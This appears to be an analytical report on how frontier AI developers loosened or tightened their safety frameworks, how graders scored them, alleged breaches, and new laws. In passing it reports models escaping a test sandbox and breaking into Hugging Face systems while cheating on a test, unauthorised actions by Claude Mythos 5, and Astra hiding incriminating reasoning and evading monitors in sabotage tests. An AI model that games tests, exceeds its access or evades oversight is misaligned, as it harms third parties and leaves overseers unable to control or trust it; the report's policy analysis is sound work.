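| Developer | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Main revision in between | Existing commitments loosened | Existing commitments tightened | New commitments |
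|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | None | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI | D+ | D | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Anthropic's grade rose after a revision that mostly loosened its existing commitments, while Google DeepMind's and xAI's fell after revisions that mostly tightened theirs. Only Meta's grade moved in the direction expected from its balance of tightened and loosened commitments.

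The Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers wrote that "Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

The finding about pauses is right about the direction, but it groups changes of very different sizes, from Anthropic's withdrawal of a firm commitment to Google DeepMind's deletion of a sentence that only said it "may" pause. Google DeepMind deleted that sentence before the December edition, when its grade was still C+, so the deletion doesn't explain why the grade fell afterwards.

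A company with a poor grade could object that the reviewers were likely to be worried about AI from the start. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI; David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk; and Sneha Revanur, who leads a group that campaigns for regulation. Companies also get credit in the index for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that rejects such a ban in good faith would score lower on that indicator.

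This objection is a good reason to be cautious about the absolute grades. Reviewers who were less concerned about catastrophe might have given Anthropic an A for the same document. The objection is weaker for comparisons between companies or over time, because a severe reviewer is presumably severe with everyone. Six of the seven reviewers had also served on the previous panel, and the panel raised the grades for two frameworks. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one or two reviewers pulled an average down.

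Small changes in grades could also come from changes in the panel. A C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B- 2.7. If one of seven reviewers gives a B+ (3.3) where a predecessor would have given a C (2.0), the average rises by almost 0.2, about half the gap between a C+ and a B-. One reviewer can have an even larger effect in areas that fewer reviewers grade. The reviewers also weigh the indicators as they see fit. A one-step rise like Anthropic's is therefore weak evidence that its framework improved.

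### Why a loosened framework can get a better grade

The main reason is that a grade measures how good a framework is now, while Zhu measures what happened to the promises in the last version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a framework scores 60 out of 100. The developer drops a strict rule on pausing, losing ten points, and adds detailed public reports, gaining 15, so the framework now scores 65. A grader will correctly record an improvement, and someone who traces the old commitments will correctly record a loosening. A rival that tightens its framework from 20 points to 30 will still get a much lower grade.

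Something like this probably happened with Anthropic. The reviewers praised its definitions, its detailed risk tiers and the outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which were new in version 3.0. The company dropped a commitment about what it would do but added several about disclosure, and graders who value disclosure could reasonably prefer the result. A grade also doesn't show which kind of commitment a framework contains, so readers learn little from the B- about what would make Anthropic stop.

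No framework got better than a B- from the panel or more than 34% from Stelling and colleagues, so a developer can lead the field and still have a weak framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the index doesn't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

Despite their different methods, the trackers all find that developers have weakened some earlier commitments. Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both criticise thresholds that outsiders can't measure, weak independent oversight, and clauses that make safeguards depend on what rivals do. Zhu likewise found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds.

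This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the trackers had worked independently. The institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the evidence, although the institute's own panel decided the grades. Zhu used some of SaferAI's examples of weakened wording to set the standard for classifying other changes. If SaferAI misread a passage in Google DeepMind's framework, the other two could have repeated the mistake. The texts are public, however, and anyone who compares the two versions of Google DeepMind's framework can clearly see the changes to its thresholds.

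Unannounced changes make grades harder to interpret. A grader who reads only the current version can't mark a company down for a promise it dropped two versions ago, and ends up judging the company's conduct against the weaker text. Zhu therefore suggests that anyone who scores a framework state which version they used and score it again after each revision.

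## Did the companies' conduct follow their written rules?

The companies did not always follow their own rules, but they were sometimes more careful than the rules required. xAI released a model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, and OpenAI probably skipped a safeguard that its framework called for. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after their models took unauthorised actions, although neither company's framework clearly required this.

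### Why a changed rule may not change anything

A company that drops a promise to test its models every three months will probably keep testing on that schedule if the tests are cheap and its engineers find them useful. If the company instead promises monthly tests, its engineers may still test only every three months if the tests delay a product and nobody outside can check.

Good conduct when caution is easy is therefore weak evidence that a rule works. Even when a company makes sacrifices to be careful, it may be responding to a recent accident or a nervous customer rather than to the rule.

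Loosening still matters when conduct stays the same, because the company can become less careful later without breaking a promise.

### Three alleged breaches

The Midas Project has described three releases that arguably broke the company's own framework. It also reports the companies' replies.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as having High capability in cybersecurity. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal use of such a model. In its safety report for the model, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it has no robust way to test. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven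 Adler, a former OpenAI employee, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

The framework's text mostly supports the critics. It mentions long-range autonomy beside this rule, but only where it explains the danger, and the list of required safeguards doesn't make autonomy a condition. OpenAI's reading would also let the company skip the safeguards whenever it was unsure how well a model could work alone, which is when they would be most useful. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the problem in its own safety report.

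On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's framework called for a new evaluation when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done "additional safety evaluations". A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

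Nobody has proved this, and it may not matter, because the rule depended on performance, not on the underlying model. A rise from 31% to 85% is hard to call immaterial, though skill at puzzles is weak evidence of skill at making weapons. If Google ran the additional evaluations, it may have followed the rule without publishing the evidence. Two months later, Google DeepMind narrowed the rule.

One week after publishing its 50% limit on dishonesty in August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on the test used for that limit. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. The Midas Project replied that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

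xAI may be right that a test of lying under pressure says little about a coding assistant, but it could have written that exemption into a rule it had published only a week before. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. This breach is easier to establish than the other two because anyone could compare two published numbers. The disputes with OpenAI and Google turn on what words such as "material" mean, and no independent body settles such questions before a release.

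### The lapses Anthropic reported

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it also reported where it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished a round of tests three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to its provisional tests. It had also run some tests without standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic said that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

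Testing without the missing techniques was the most serious of these lapses, because a test that underestimates a model can fail to show that it has crossed a threshold. But Anthropic said its models were still well short of the thresholds. Outsiders know about the lapses only because the company disclosed them, so counting known lapses would make an open company look worse than a secretive one.

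### ASL-3 and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it was unsure whether the model needed them. The safeguards combined tighter security for the model's weights with measures to stop people using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 was close to plain compliance, though it may look like more caution than the rules required. Since tightening its testing rule in October 2024, Anthropic had been required to show that a model was far from the thresholds, and it could not show this for Opus 4. The tighter rule probably changed what the company did. But eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the earlier standard.

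Claude Mythos Preview is a better example of caution that no written rule required. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and instead gave access to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair them. Anthropic's policy had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, and in February the company had dropped the list of possible dangers that included them.

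A company gives up less by restricting a release than by pausing, because it can keep developing the model and charge the customers it admits. Still, Anthropic gave up sales that its written policy would have allowed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic has replaced many of its fixed rules with Risk Reports, so outsiders now have to assess its judgement as well as whether it kept its rules. On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August report that covers models acting against their developers' wishes in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such behaviour was low as of July.

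METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. If METR is right, a more capable model could be considerably more dangerous even with the same safeguards.

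The review showed that outside reviewers can find things the public can't. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was free to publish harsh criticism but could not make Anthropic act on it.

### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI's framework faced a harder challenge in July 2026. While OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere, and no human had directed them to attack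 anyone.

OpenAI had tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Its framework calls for tests on a version of a model that rarely refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. But OpenAI was also not monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI says its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

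Staff had also missed earlier warnings. In late May one team noticed models communicating with each other and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI traced the breach to its own models only after a security alert on 19 July.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its framework here, though the event shows why the rule on safeguards against misaligned models is needed. That rule, which was also at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, covers large-scale internal deployment, and it is debatable whether a test counts as that.

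### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of the breach. The team worked out whether models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff now lead the work on separate risks.

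The argument is therefore partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI's framework leaves formal decisions to its safety advisory group, its leadership and a board committee, so reorganising the staff below them would not violate it. But a reorganisation could make the framework less effective if nobody is responsible for dangers that fall into more than one team's area, such as a model that is good at both hacking and evading its monitors.

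### The first pauses

After the breach, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It described the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and added that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had used the time to isolate its research systems better and to extend its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework.

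On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model not involved in the breach, met its Critical capability threshold for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns, though Anthropic had already held back the general release of Mythos Preview.

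Anthropic also paused some training. In late July it emerged that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, one of two such incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic disclosed the pause about two weeks after *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

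In February, Anthropic had given up its general commitment to pause, but within six months it paused voluntarily. This is good evidence that a company can loosen its rules without becoming less careful. But it doesn't show that the old commitment was unnecessary, because both companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, and an if-then commitment is supposed to make a company stop before that happens.

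The pauses also had causes outside the frameworks. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if needed, and some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. Adler, who now helps run an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

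### What OpenAI did when a model became Critical

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The company had first said less than four weeks earlier that it could not rule out the rating.

| Version 2 of the framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | From 7 August, paused Astra work that did not meet its new requirements and let other Astra work continue |
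| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Added isolation and monitoring, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August |
| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Decided by 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities |
| "expect to further update" the framework before any model becomes Critical | Announced an update on 18 August, but rated and released Astra before publishing one |

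Whether OpenAI followed the rule on halting depends on when Astra became Critical. If Astra became Critical only when OpenAI rated it so, nothing had to stop before 1 September, and by then the new requirements existed. But under this reading, a company could avoid ever halting by delaying the rating until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI did more than this reading required, because it paused much of the work while the rating was only a possibility. Outsiders can't check whether its new requirements amount to a "Critical standard", because OpenAI has described them only in general terms.

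The evidence for releasing Astra was substantial. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach to see whether a model would attack the systems around it when given a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

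Yet Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. If a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, version 2 suggests requiring a case for those safeguards that holds up despite that ability. OpenAI says it relies mainly on the model's alignment and uses monitoring as an additional layer. That may be enough, but OpenAI judged this itself, and its framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

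OpenAI did not update its framework before it had a Critical model. This broke no firm promise, because OpenAI had written only that it expected to do so. But version 2 of the framework had left the Critical standard to be specified later, and an update would have been the natural place to publish it.

### The second pause and the missing framework

OpenAI paused a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after another model got out of its isolated environment. The company had restarted its largest run 23 days before this pause, under controls meant to keep models isolated, so those controls were probably weaker than it had thought.

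During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases, in which it proposed requiring safety documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be stricter than version 2, which requires sufficient safeguards during development only for Critical models. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warned that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

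In October OpenAI also said it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). On 18 November it set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, including a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

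OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The company was still working on it in late September, and it was not among the newest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page on 10 November. The November post covers some of the same topics, but OpenAI published it under a separate title, not as a new version of the framework.

By its own account, OpenAI now follows some rules that are stricter than those in its framework. This is better than following looser ones, but OpenAI has announced many of the stricter rules in blog posts, and it could drop them without revising the framework or listing the change in a changelog. For now, outsiders who want to judge a release against the framework must use version 2, which OpenAI considers out of date.

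## Do the new laws stop a developer from weakening its framework?

The new laws do not stop a developer from weakening its framework. California's law lets a developer loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new text and gives a reason, and New York's law will work the same way from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to setting a minimum, but the companies that sign it still decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish separate frameworks to meet legal requirements, so the rules on revision may not apply to their voluntary frameworks.

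The table compares the rules in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | July 2025 (publication) | 1 January 2027 |
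| Duty after a revision | Publish the new text and a justification, if the change is material | Write a changelog of "how and why", with a version number and date | Same as California |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days to give the EU's AI Office the full text | 30 days |
| Regular review | Every year | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may be inadequate | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | None in the code; fines come under the EU's AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
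| Ban on loosening | None | None, but the framework must be "at least state-of-the-art" | None |

The framework requirements in the two state laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Signing the EU code is voluntary and is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

### What a justification leaves out

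Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and outside evaluators. The company decides what to promise on each, so it could arguably cover outside evaluators by saying that it uses them when it finds them helpful.

The law doesn't define a "material modification", and it requires a company to explain why it made one but not to list what changed. A developer that dropped ten testing rules and published the new text with a paragraph about keeping pace with faster releases would probably comply, but readers would have to compare the two versions to find out which rules were dropped.

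They might also learn of a change late. On its face, the law lets a developer change a rule on 1 June, release a model under the new rule on 10 June, and publish the change on 30 June. California's Attorney General could argue that the published version still applied on 10 June, but the law doesn't settle the point.

A legal minimum can even lead a company to weaken its own promise. Microsoft cited its regulatory obligations when it switched to yearly reviews of its framework in February 2026. Google DeepMind switched from a yearly update to a yearly review that April, which also matches the wording of California's law, though the company may have had other reasons.

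California is stricter about comparisons with rivals. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from sources other than AI models like the developer's own. A company therefore can't dismiss a danger on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. The EU code does allow one such comparison, exempting a model from the security commitments if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

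### The EU's partial minimum

Signatories of the EU code may develop, release or use a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. They write the criteria themselves, but for the main dangers they must set "measurable" tiers of capability, include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. They must also review whether they have followed their own frameworks, and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

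These limits could apply to some of the loosening developers have already done. If Google DeepMind uses its AI research threshold as a tier under the code, the AI Office could ask how anyone would measure progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" now that the company has removed the 2x figure.

xAI's June 2026 revision shows how a company can adopt the code's language and become less specific. The sentence that replaced its 50% limit on dishonesty, about applying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, closely follows a sentence in the code. But the code's sentence tells companies to apply criteria that they have defined elsewhere. Unless xAI has set measurable tiers in another part of its framework, it has copied the instruction without carrying it out.

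The "state-of-the-art" requirement is harder to apply because it could mean either the best known methods or what leading developers actually do. A company can't lower the first standard by dropping a safeguard, but the second falls when leading developers all loosen their frameworks.

### What New York took out

New York's original law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, had a firmer limit. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required a yearly independent audit and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

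Under that version, a developer could still have loosened its framework, but it couldn't have released a model with unreasonable risks, even if its new framework allowed the release. Hochul had signed on condition that lawmakers amend the law, and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed that prohibition and the audit and cut the penalties by 90%.

New York's final text is slightly more demanding than California's in requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. New York's financial regulator will also be able to add reporting and publication requirements.

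### Penalties for breaking a rule

In both states, only the attorney general can sue to penalise a company for failing to follow its own framework. The possible penalty gives the framework legal force that a voluntary one lacks. It also gives a company that expects to miss a target a reason to change the target first, since the company can be penalised for breaking its framework but not for weakening it.

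The Midas Project argues that a $1 million fine is too small to deter anyone, and notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. But a company could face several penalties at once, and a public finding that it had broken its safety rules might hurt it more than the fine by driving away customers and staff. The Midas Project also wrote in spring 2026 that no one was making the companies follow their rules.

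xAI may have missed California's deadline in the summer. It loosened 24 commitments in its framework on 30 June 2026, and Zhu found no published explanation. If this is the framework that xAI publishes under SB 53, a justification was due by 30 July. It probably is, because xAI had renamed it a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", close to the law's own term, two days before the law took effect. But xAI may have published a justification that Zhu didn't find.

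### Why companies write two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It said this would be its framework under SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy" and reflect what it thought best practice should be. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and serves as both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law.

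There are practical reasons for the split. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for much worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence, and declines to adopt any legal definition. The compliance framework is therefore broader in some ways. For example, it has tiers for cyberattacks, while the voluntary policy had no cyberattack threshold when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

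But the split affects which promises the state can enforce. If OpenAI broke a rule that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, it would not be violating the framework it published under SB 53. The Attorney General might still have a case under another part of the law, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That part could cover a voluntary policy, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

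A developer can change its binding compliance framework as easily as its voluntary policy. Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories of its compliance framework on 2 March 2026, six days after rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. It made further changes in June and July, each within about two weeks of a similar change to the voluntary policy. In the March changelog, which Zhu reprints, Anthropic gave as its reason that the new tiers "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", but it didn't identify which tiers became stricter or looser. Readers can't compare the texts because the earlier versions have been withdrawn.

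### One commitment in both documents

Anthropic's rule on security audits shows how much a promise can change between the two kinds of document. The table uses the passages Zhu matched.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Frontier Compliance Framework 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | "We expect this to include" | Controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed" |
| Checks on controls | An audit of a sample, to see whether they work in practice | No method given |
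| Checks on risk assessments | Independent validation of the results | Third-party risk assessments |
| Simulated attacks | Broad, independent tests by "industry-renowned" experts | Penetration testing, with no requirements for the testers |
| Penalty under SB 53 | Only if the text was materially false or misleading | Up to $1 million if Anthropic doesn't comply |

The state gained the power to enforce Anthropic's promise of outside testing after the promise had become much easier to keep. If Anthropic had hired a little-known firm to run one narrow test each year under the old text, an outsider could have objected that the testers were not renowned and the test was not broad, but could not have done anything about it. The Attorney General could now sue over the same arrangement, but Anthropic could reply that it meets the new text because a yearly test is regular and an outside firm is independent.

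### Thin law or ambitious policy?

The Midas Project thinks the split between Anthropic's compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy generally works this way. It calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the policy and says the framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. On this view, only Anthropic's vague promises are binding. An auditor checking Anthropic against the compliance framework would probably pass the company.

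The case for the split is that a company will promise more if it can't be sued over a failed experiment. Anthropic might have tried hard and still missed its goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. A company that could be fined for missing such goals would set easier ones.

This is a good argument for keeping research goals voluntary. It is weaker for safeguards that a company already has and is sure it can maintain, because the company gives up little by making those binding. The split also didn't preserve Anthropic's most ambitious promise. When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensured that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". About two months later it openly dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented this.

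### Should lawmakers set the standards?

The AI policy writer Dean Ball defends laws that let companies decide what their frameworks contain. According to The Midas Project's summary of his view, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should lead instead.

The history of the frameworks partly supports him. If a law in 2023 had required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, companies would still have to run them on that schedule, even though models now often improve without a major new training run. A law could also have locked in OpenAI's original cybersecurity threshold, which hardly any model could ever have met.

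The Midas Project agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to leaving them to the companies. It points to accounting, where an independent nonprofit writes the rules for American companies under a federal regulator's oversight. It also mentions a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government to set the results it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

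Ball's argument also doesn't rule out limits on how companies revise their frameworks. A law could require 60 days' notice before a weaker rule takes effect, or keep the old rule in force for models already in training. Lawmakers could do either without knowing the right threshold for a biological weapons test.

Congress could override state AI laws, as the White House urged it to do in March 2026. In June OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

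### Did revisions become more open in 2026?

Of the revisions that had a published account, Zhu compared the three from before SB 53 took effect with the five from after. The share of material changes that developers didn't fully announce rose from 60% (92 of 153) to 67% (160 of 239), and the share they didn't mention at all rose from 23% to 35%. Loosenings fell from 78% to 72% of the changes to existing commitments.

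So there is no sign that the law made developers more open, but eight revisions are too few to measure its effect. Most of the companies appear only before or only after the date. Meta, Microsoft and Naver are only in the later group, and Microsoft had the highest rate of all. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in both groups. Anthropic became less open about its changes, while Google DeepMind became more open.

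The comparison also isn't a direct test of the law. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy, which is not its framework under SB 53. Even if every company complied fully, the number of unannounced changes might not fall, because a company can justify a revision without listing what it changed.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require such a list. For each material change to a commitment, the developer would state what changed and in which direction, so that readers could check the entry against the text. An entry for Anthropic's version 3.0 might read: "Comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute: removed. Looser." By Zhu's count, the full list would have had 86 entries, and OpenAI's for 2025 would have had 42. Writing these entries would be a modest amount of work for companies of that size, since they presumably know what they meant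 to change.

Zhu says that a redline would meet the duty automatically, though readers would still have to interpret the edits themselves. A redline would also help little with a complete rewrite, where nearly every line is new. And a redline of one document can't show that a rule has moved to another. In a redline of version 3.0, Anthropic's audit rule would have appeared as a deletion, with nothing to direct readers to the compliance framework.

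A written list avoids these problems but relies on the developer to judge which changes are material. Zhu warns that companies might comply in form only, for instance by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. Publishing both a redline and a list is probably best, because readers can check each against the other.

Regulators may not need new legislation to get a list of the changes developers make to their frameworks. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, New York's regulator could use its power to add publication requirements. The EU's AI Office already receives every version of a signatory's framework and could compare the versions itself. But a duty attached to these laws would cover only the frameworks that companies publish to comply with them, so Anthropic could still rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy without listing the changes.

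## Is competition the cause of the loosening?

Competition probably explains the most important loosening, Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause alone. It plainly explains the clauses about rivals, but much less of the rest. Developers dropped some rules because those rules worked badly, and others when a model was about to trigger them. New laws and a change in US politics came too late to have started the loosening, though both seem to have influenced later revisions.

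### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When developers should loosen | Which rules they should loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | When rivals are close | Rules that cost time or sales a rival would gain |
| Learning | After trying a rule out | Rules that failed or wasted effort, while tightening others |
| Thresholds coming near | Shortly before a model triggers a rule | Rules that are about to cost something |
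| Legal exposure | As a law that enforces frameworks approaches | Precise promises in the document the law covers |
| US politics | After the change of president in January 2025 | Rules that relied on governments to act, mainly at American companies |

The explanations overlap because a company nearing a threshold that requires a pause stands to lose far more money if its rivals would keep selling during the pause.

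Asking whether a company with no rivals would have made the same change helps show whether competition caused it. Such a company might well have lengthened Anthropic's three-month testing interval to give its staff time to improve the tests. It might also have disliked pausing, because it would have earned less for a few months. But it could not have argued that others would overtake it if it paused.

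### Did the loosening follow the competition?

Anthropic's October 2024 revision is the hardest for several of the explanations to account for. By Zhu's count, it loosened 47 existing commitments and tightened ten. Anthropic published it three weeks before Donald Trump won the presidential election and almost a year before California passed its law on frameworks, when its models were still well short of the thresholds. The remaining explanations are learning and competition. Learning fits well, because Anthropic had just spent a year using its first policy. Competition is also possible, but Anthropic already had strong rivals when it wrote the pledge in 2023.

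The race has since sped up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Loosenings fell slightly as a share of the changes to existing commitments. Without Anthropic, the share fell from 75% before 2026 to 60% in 2026. If competition were the main cause, loosenings should have become more common as the race sped up.

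This is only moderate evidence against competition as the cause. A company can drop a strict rule only once, so later revisions may have had less left to loosen. The counts also stop in July 2026 and weight a withdrawn pause the same as any other change.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision fits the competition explanation better. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A company in a hurry would both loosen its framework and shorten its reviews. But OpenAI had also automated many of its tests, which would shorten reviews even if the company were in no hurry.

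Anthropic loosened some rules just before they would have constrained it. It narrowed its rule on insiders eight days before releasing its first ASL-3 model, and removed a threshold for AI research two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out having reached it. Amodei has since said that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, which were much more capable, in February 2026, the same month as the second change, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026).

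The timing suggests a link, but Drake Thomas has said that Anthropic staff could already see early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic also held Mythos back from general release until June, though no rule required it to. And when OpenAI's Astra model neared the Critical threshold that summer, OpenAI slowed its work instead of moving the threshold. Approaching thresholds seem to explain when particular rules were dropped better than they explain why Anthropic wanted a different kind of policy.

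Legal exposure is a poor explanation for the end of Anthropic's pause pledge. By February 2026 Anthropic had a separate document for California's law, so dropping the pledge from its voluntary policy hardly reduced its legal risk. OpenAI's conduct is further evidence against this explanation, because it left its voluntary framework unchanged when it published its own compliance document in May 2026.

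The legal explanation fits the vague wording better. Google DeepMind removed numbers from its thresholds two months after the EU published its code of practice, and xAI replaced its limit on dishonesty with language close to the code's. A company that expects a regulator to read its framework has a reason to avoid numbers it might fail to meet, but neither company has given that as its reason.

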